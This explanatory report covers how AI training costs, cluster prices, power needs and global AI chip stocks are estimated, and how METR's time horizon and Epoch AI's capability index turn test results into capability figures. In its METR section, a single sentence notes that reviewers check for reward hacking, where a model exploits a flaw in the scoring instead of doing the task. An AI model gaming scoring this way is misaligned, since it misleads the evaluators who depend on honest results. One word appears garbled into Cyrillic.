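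Most of the money for final runs went to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, so the rental cost comes to roughly $390 million.

Total spending has since grown quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The research firm Sacra gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. These totals include the cost of running models for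 customers, so they are only an upper limit on what a company spent on research and training.

### The price of a cluster

To estimate what a company pays for a whole cluster, Epoch AI uses a reported figure if there is one. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their price and applies three adjustments. For 100,000 H100s at an assumed $25,000 each, the calculation is:

| Step | Multiplier | Running total |
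|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | none | $2.50 billion |
| Rest of each server | 1.64 | $4.10 billion |
| Network between servers | 1.23 | $5.04 billion |
| Discount for large buyers | 0.85 | $4.29 billion |

The factor of 1.64 comes from Cottier and colleagues, who divided the price of an Nvidia server by the price of its eight chips bought individually. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100, and they used the average for all other chips, including the H100. A separate cost breakdown of an H100 server implies a ratio of about 1.4, although it counts some connecting hardware with the chips. Using 1.4 would lower the cluster's estimated cost to about $3.7 billion.

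The 1.23 multiplier is based on an estimate, from Nvidia's reference design for H100 systems, that networking makes up 19% of a cluster's total cost. Servers make up the other 81%, so the total is the server cost divided by 0.81, or multiplied by 1.23. Multiplying by 1.19 would be a mistake, because the 19% is a share of the total cost, not the server cost. For clusters of 4,096 chips or more, which need an extra layer of switches, the estimated networking share is 20%. Using that share would raise the multiplier to 1.25 and add about $70 million to the example.

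The discount is the least well-supported part of the formula. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses 15%, mainly because that figure brought its estimates closest to the costs that owners had reported. Most of those reports were for public-sector systems, whose buyers may get different terms than large technology companies do. The paper also cites evidence of a 33% discount for Microsoft and nearly 50% for a US national laboratory. Because the paper used the reported costs to choose the discount, agreement with them can't confirm that the formula is right.

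An estimator also has to know what the starting price covers. If $25,000 were one-eighth of the price of a complete server, multiplying by 1.64 would count the rest of the server twice. If it already included the discount that large buyers negotiate, multiplying by 0.85 would apply that discount twice.

Pilz and colleagues expect estimates from this formula to be accurate only to within a factor of about three, even with the right starting price. The estimates cover only hardware. Building the data centre would add about $1.6 billion for a cluster that needs 140 megawatts, at the $11.7 million per megawatt that the paper cites.

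### The power a cluster needs

The power formula works in the same way:

Peak power = chip power × number of chips × server overhead × facility overhead

An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. The servers' processors, memory, fans and other equipment also draw power. Epoch AI calculates this overhead from Nvidia's DGX H100 server, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which its eight chips account for 5.6. Multiplying the chips' 70 megawatts by the ratio of those two figures, 1.82, gives a total of 127.4 megawatts.

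The facility overhead, or power usage effectiveness (PUE), accounts for cooling and electrical losses. It is the power entering the data centre divided by the power that reaches the computers. Epoch AI's database of models uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. Its database of GPU clusters starts from a report commissioned by the US government, which put the average for specialised AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the national average for all data centres. Pilz and colleagues subtracted the same 0.29 from the national average for other years, which gave 1.10 for 2025.

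| Source of the assumptions | Server overhead | Facility overhead | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database of models, 2025 | 1.82 | 1.08 | 138 MW |
| Epoch AI's database of clusters, 2025 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 140 MW |
| Epoch AI's database of clusters, 2023 | 1.82 | 1.14 | 145 MW |
| Pilz and colleagues' original paper, 2025 | 2.03 | 1.10 | 156 MW |

The two databases differ by only 2% for 2025, but the choice of server overhead matters more. Pilz and colleagues originally used a factor of 2.03, which they also attributed to the DGX H100's specifications. This makes the estimate about 12% higher than a factor of 1.82 does.

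All these figures are for peak power. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips use about 75% of their rated maximum during training, so the same cluster might average about 105 megawatts. Confusing peak with average power can cause a larger error than any of the overhead assumptions. The Top500 list of supercomputers reports average power during a test, so Pilz and colleagues multiply its figures by 1.5 to estimate the peak.

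### Using power to check a chip count

If someone has independently measured or disclosed a site's power, an estimator can use the formula in reverse to check a claimed chip count. With overheads of 1.82 and 1.10, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with a 50-megawatt supply could run at most about 36,000 H100s at full power. A claim of 100,000 would be implausible. A 150-megawatt supply would be consistent with that claim but wouldn't prove it, because the owner might not have filled the building yet.

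How much computing a gigawatt supports also depends on the type of chip. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.36 million of them, fewer than the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI calculated. The difference is probably because OpenAI also uses newer chips that do more computing per watt.

Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between calculated and reported power for the clusters whose owners had published a power figure, about 15% of their dataset. This shows the formula distinguishes large clusters from small ones, but an error that scaled every estimate by the same factor wouldn't lower the correlation. Replacing 2.03 with 1.82 throughout would have left the correlation almost unchanged.

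Pilz and colleagues calculated the power figures for most clusters in the dataset from the number of chips, so those figures can't be used to check the chip counts. When Epoch AI doesn't know a cluster's chip type, it sometimes estimates computing speed from the power supply, so the power supply can't be used to check that estimate.

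## Estimating how many AI chips exist

The cost and power formulas both start with a number of chips. The owner of a cluster may announce that number, but nobody publishes a worldwide count. Epoch AI estimates one, mainly from company accounts. For chips that one company sells to another, it generally divides the seller's revenue by an estimated price. Amazon designs chips for its own data centres and rents out the chips, so it has no chip sales to report. Epoch AI originally estimated the number of Amazon's chips from those data centres.

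### Nvidia

Every quarter, Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue separately from its networking revenue. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year ending January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown by chip model, but it gives many of the figures needed for one when it discusses its earnings. It reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, for the quarter that ended in January 2025. It said Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter. The H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, belong to the Hopper generation and brought in roughly 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024.

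Rounded figures for the year to January 2025 show how the calculation works:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute revenue | stated by Nvidia | $102.3 billion |
| Hardware only | × 0.97 | $99.2 billion |
| H100s and H200s only | × 0.80 | $79.4 billion |
| Number of chips | ÷ $28,200 | 2.8 million |

The $28,200 is the middle of a range from $25,000 to $32,000. The bottom of the range gives 3.2 million chips and the top gives 2.5 million.

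Epoch AI had to reconcile reports that differ by up to a factor of two to choose that range. The reports come from SemiAnalysis, CNBC, the Financial Times, public price lists and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

| Report | Price per H100 | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, May 2023 | about $24,000 | the chip alone |
| SemiAnalysis, May 2023 | about $34,000 | the chip and its share of a server |
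| Analysts cited by CNBC, March 2024 | $25,000 to $40,000 | not stated |
| SemiAnalysis in the Financial Times, September 2024 | $20,000 to $23,000 | the chip, after a price cut |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | about $23,700 | the chip and its share of a server, for the largest buyers |
| Public price lists | about $35,000 | the chip and its share of a server |
| Huang, late 2025 | about $25,000 | average for all H100s and H200s sold outside China |

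Much of the disagreement is about what the price covers. Nvidia sells some chips in complete servers and others to companies such as Dell that build their own servers, and its compute revenue includes both. The calculation therefore needs the average compute revenue per chip, which is higher than the price of a bare chip. This average is probably much closer to the price of a bare chip than to the price of a server, because complete servers made up only 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to one 2023 estimate.

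The H200 also raises the average price because it has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100. Memory costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the H200 costs Nvidia about $1,000 more to make. At Nvidia's usual profit margin of about 75%, that would add about $4,000 to the price. Nvidia has never said how many H100s and H200s it sold separately, so Epoch AI treats them as one product.

It settled on $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023, when H100s were scarce, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. It raised the 2024 and 2025 ranges partly to allow for server sales and partly to fit Huang's statement of how many chips Nvidia had sold, so that statement is no longer a fully independent test of the model.

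Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia's customers mostly buy these chips in racks of 72. Estimates of a rack's price range from $2.6 million (the bank HSBC) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis). That is $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but it includes networking equipment, which Nvidia counts separately. Epoch AI took $35,000 to $40,000 as the likely range for the first version of the chip, then widened it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it describes as "somewhat unprincipled".

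Price is the least reliable input to estimates of how many Nvidia chips exist. Nvidia reports its revenue and provides much of the evidence for how to split it, but prices come mostly from analysts and journalists, who often don't say what those prices include.

Assigning $1 billion to the wrong chip generation in the split would change the number of chips by about a quarter and the amount of computing, measured in H100e, by almost half. At the middle of the price ranges, $1 billion buys about 35,500 H100s or H200s, each of which counts as one H100e. It buys only 27,000 Blackwell chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each as 2.53 H100e, for a total of about 68,000.

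### Google

Google designs its TPU chips with Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google. Neither company publishes the number of chips, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue. For 2024 the calculation is:

1. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI chips and related networking products.
2. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up 65% to 70% of this, or roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion.
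3. The other main customer for custom chips was Meta, which reported spending $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

For 2025, Broadcom's $20 billion of AI revenue implies about $13 billion for custom chips. Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for about 90% of that, or $12 billion. It also scaled up the 2024 figure by about 75%, the growth in Google's capital spending, and got $12 billion to $13 billion.

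The next step is to estimate the price. Epoch AI adds up what Broadcom pays for the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the remaining parts and assembly. It then converts this cost into a price:

Price = cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500, because the cost is the remaining 40% of the price. The margin is uncertain too. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn about the same margin as the company overall, then around 75%, but the bank UBS estimated 55%. Epoch AI uses 50% to 65% for recent years, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make could sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860.

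| TPU version | Cost to make | Range of prices to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950 to $1,400 | $2,000 to $3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300 to $2,900 | $5,000 to $7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | $3,400 to $5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | $9,800 to $14,700 | $12,000 |

Because the prices differ so much, the number of chips depends on which versions Google bought. At the median prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips, 2 million v5p chips or 1 million v7 chips. The mix is the weakest part of the estimate because Google doesn't disclose it, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts, which outsiders can't check.

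In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate of Google's TPUs. It assumed that Google had switched to new versions faster than previously thought, and it lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated total computing capacity rose by 36%, mainly because the new estimate included a larger share of advanced models.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to estimate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of its 2025 fiscal year. Subtracting one customer's disclosed spending no longer isolates Google's share. The mix of chips is also changing, because Broadcom has begun production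 shipments of another TPU, the 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

### Amazon

Amazon's main AI chip in 2025 was Trainium2, and Anthropic was the chip's largest user. Epoch AI estimated how many Trainium2 chips existed by starting with two large data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate the number of chips running there, then scaled up that number to include chips elsewhere.

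| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Chips at Madison, Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | none given | 70% to 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | none given | 60% to 90% |
| All Trainium2 chips | 1.9 million | 1.3 million to 2.7 million |

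The two sites together had about 1.03 million chips. Dividing that by the midpoints of the two share ranges, 77.5% and 75%, gives about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 million is slightly higher because it comes from a simulation that drew values from across all the ranges.

Some evidence supports the first share. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the two new sites, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. If Anthropic kept those older chips, the new sites could account for at most about 85% of the year-end capacity.

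Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips is the weakest input to the estimate, and Epoch AI calls it a "rough guess". SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer and used far more of the chips than Amazon did itself, but that isn't enough to work out a percentage. Lowering the share from 90% to 60% raises the estimated total by half. Varying the other share across its full range changes the total by only about a fifth.

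The satellite evidence is more useful as a minimum, because the chips at the two sites exist whatever share of the total they represent. Epoch AI's first total from this kind of evidence, published in January 2026, was 2.5 million chips, well above the 1.9 million in the table. Epoch AI has since switched to Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million.

### Other chipmakers

AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so Epoch AI has to estimate the AI chips' share before it can use prices to work out how many were sold. It relies mainly on AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch AI uses analysts' production figures.

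Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, disclosed that it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips meant for other devices, which left about 110,000 AI chips. These calculations normally start with a price, but here Epoch AI derived it by dividing the revenue by the number of AI chips, which gave an average of about $8,500.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

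H100e measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic. It leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a language model. To generate a token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200. If a model has 70 billion active parameters stored in 8 bits each, reading them all takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H200 about 15. At one token per reading, a user could get at most about 48 tokens per second from the H100 and 69 from the H200, yet each chip counts as one H100e.

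H100e also leaves out the connections between chips, which matter when a model is too large for one chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, an H100 can exchange 450 gigabytes per second with the other seven chips in its group, but only 50 with chips outside that group. Most Blackwell chips come in racks that link 72 chips. The H800 that DeepSeek used counts as a full H100e despite its slower connections.

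Newer chips can also compute faster by using 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis lists a 4-bit speed for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, but none for the H100. Comparing the two chips by their 8-bit speeds leaves out this advantage.

These differences affect measured growth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compared chips for inference, or running trained models, using an index that includes memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) used this index to estimate growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. That capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. H100e is therefore a poor measure of how many AI agents the world's chips can run.

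### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that the chipmakers it covers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, at least half of them in 2025. Nvidia accounted for more than 13 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million. The estimate probably rose because of later sales data and the upward revision of TPU capacity.

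Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 16 million of the 20 million chips were in use, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The sales total includes chips that owners have since retired, though these are probably few compared with recent purchases. It omits smaller chipmakers, which Epoch AI believes have less than 10% of the world's capacity, and Amazon's newer Trainium3.

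The total has grown quickly since then. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times the roughly 10 million H100e sold in 2025, the cumulative total will reach about 45 million H100e by the end of the year. This figure is only an extrapolation, because it doesn't use each company's 2026 sales.

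Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster rate, but for total available capacity rather than new sales. The estimate also goes back to 2022, so it includes the 2023 boom, when quarterly sales were growing by a factor of about six a year.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the sales totals and estimates each large company's share from chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and news of major purchases. Rented chips count as the cloud provider's. Chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules mostly go into a category for China, and Epoch AI has since added an estimate of chips smuggled there.

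Chips without an identified owner go into a category called "Other". Its size depends on subtracting the chips of every identified owner, so it is vulnerable to bookkeeping mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips and had counted the equivalent of about 1 million H100s twice, around 5% of the world total.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a list of chip owners is little help in estimating how many they use. Epoch AI estimates their use mainly from electrical power. For OpenAI, it assumes that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allowing for a short installation delay. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much computing. A megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s, or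 enough Blackwell chips to match about 1,210 H100s.

A typical mix of the two generations provides about 945 H100e per megawatt, which gives about 1.8 million H100e for OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 million comes from the full model, which also includes older A100s. Epoch AI assigns a 90% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment. If it also covers cooling and other uses, the power available for computing was smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

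Anthropic hasn't disclosed its power capacity, so Epoch AI uses an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, wrote for investors. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips used about half of this power, at 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs used the rest, at 977 H100e per megawatt. This gives a total of about 1.2 million H100e.

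Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million H100e in operation. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because outsiders have to guess how much of the parent companies' computing power goes to the laboratories. Both parent companies also use AI chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents some out.

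Epoch AI also counts chips differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes the chips used this way for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them, but tries to exclude those Microsoft uses this way for OpenAI's models. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to almost 2.2 million.

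## Turning test results into a capability figure

Even a model's developer can judge its capability only by test scores, so researchers must decide what a capability figure should mean before calculating one. Two widely used figures are the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. Both combine results from easy and hard tests, so they need a way to measure difficulty. METR uses the time people need to do a task, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from the AI models' scores.

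### Tasks, human times and AI attempts

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

The first version used 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased this to 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data. Some, such as looking up a fact, take seconds or minutes, and others take many hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

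To find a task's length, METR typically has about four professionals attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth fails. METR would ignore the failure and get two hours, while the ordinary average of the three times would be two hours and 20 minutes. According to METR's note on the method's limitations, the two averages usually differ by about 25%, and counting failures as evidence of a longer task would also increase the times.

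Another bias works in the opposite direction. The people METR hires are new to each project, like freelancers, so they probably take longer than an expert who does similar work every day.

METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate for each. The problem is worst for tasks that take eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of the 31, and these long tasks largely determine the newest models' results.

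The AI model runs in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it take many steps. METR first tests scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks, then has the model attempt each of the main tasks six times. Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary.

### From success rates to a time horizon

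For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a higher chance of success at every task length, and a higher β makes that chance fall faster as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that the family doesn't dominate the result.

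At 50% success the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so log₂(t) = α ÷ β. At 80% success the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so log₂(t) has to be lower by 1.386 ÷ β. This gives:

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.386 ÷ β)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's report on the same model. A β of 0.565 fits both figures. Dividing 1.386 by 0.565 gives 2.45, and 2 to the power of 2.45 is about 5.5, so the 80% horizon is 137 ÷ 5.5, or 25 minutes. The same curve gives a task length for any other success rate:

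| Chance of success | Odds | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 12.5 hours |

Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon isn't independent evidence of a model's ability. If a model gets better only at very long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

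For 99% success, the curve would give GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at this level. METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no errors in the tasks or the marking. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length.

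### The interval around a time horizon

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite and on luck in the model's attempts. A bootstrap creates many imitation datasets by drawing at random from the real one:

1. Draw 79 families from the 79 in the suite, allowing repeats, so that some families appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
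3. For each task drawn, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to the resulting data and record the horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the 95% interval. The bootstrap draws whole families because a model that fails one task in a family will often fail the others too. Ten similar tasks therefore provide less information than ten unrelated ones, and drawing tasks without regard to family would make the interval too narrow.

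The original suite gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The larger suite gave 320 minutes, with a narrower interval of 170 to 729, but the top is still more than four times the bottom. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to fail at the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both horizons.

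The bootstrap treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. The bootstrap also can't show whether METR's tasks are typical of software work, because it only draws from those tasks.

### The doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and dividing 1 by the slope gives the doubling time.

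Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the larger suite, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 91, or about 6.5 doublings, so it doubled roughly every 151 days. METR's trend line, which also includes the models released in between, gives 131 days.

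The original results, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 comparison of the two suites gives different rates for different periods:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Growth per year, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
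| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row matches partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their original horizons in both columns. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, although the two columns cover mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days).

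Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the steady growth is a finding rather than an assumption of METR's method. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, but an exponential curve fitted much better. A doubling may not represent the same amount of progress across the scale, however, since Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

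### Models that outgrow the tasks

METR can locate the 50% point reliably only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. When a model fails few tasks, its result also depends more on how METR fits the curve. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

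An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added this result in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the 228-task suite. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, so if a model succeeds at nearly every task, the suite can barely distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

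METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the updated suite includes much longer tasks. Relying on a report in The Information, he писes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Faisal's figures are second-hand and given without intervals.

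### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon of two hours describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes people, not how long a model works without help. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could do the problems separately.

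The figure also applies only to the kind of task in the suite. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. In its note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on the original software suite.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained, have clear goals and need no cooperation with other people, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside each company. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam estimated those benchmark horizons from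 ECI scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

Some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, so an employer can't hand over every task shorter than its 50% horizon. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work a company can automate. A more capable model may need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

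In its note, METR is more confident in the long-run growth rate than in any single horizon. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error confined to long tasks would be more serious, because it would affect recent models more than old ones and so change the growth rate. METR can't rule out such an error, because most of the long tasks have only estimated times.

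### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's method requires a human time for every task, and most benchmarks don't provide one. Epoch AI can combine such benchmarks because it estimates their difficulty from the scores. It uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's formula is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

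C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The fit depends on models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. If the same models score around 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder. A new model tested only on the second can then go on the same scale as models tested only on the first. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and making no assumptions about how capability depends on compute or release date.

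Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
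| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 gains 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI would account for most of the gain in a plain average of the two scores. The pattern reverses for stronger models. Under the formula, going from 169 to 174 raises the expected WeirdML score from 87% to 91%, but the ARC-AGI score only from 99.3% to 99.8%. A steep benchmark separates models well when they are close to its difficulty, while a shallow one is useful over a wider range.

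### The anchors and the meaning of a score

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes. The test results therefore can't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a point is.

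Epoch AI sets the zero point and unit size of the ECI scale by fixing two models' scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the fit placed them at 1 and 3 on its internal scale, each internal unit would equal 10 ECI points, and a model at 4 would score 160. The two fixed scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.

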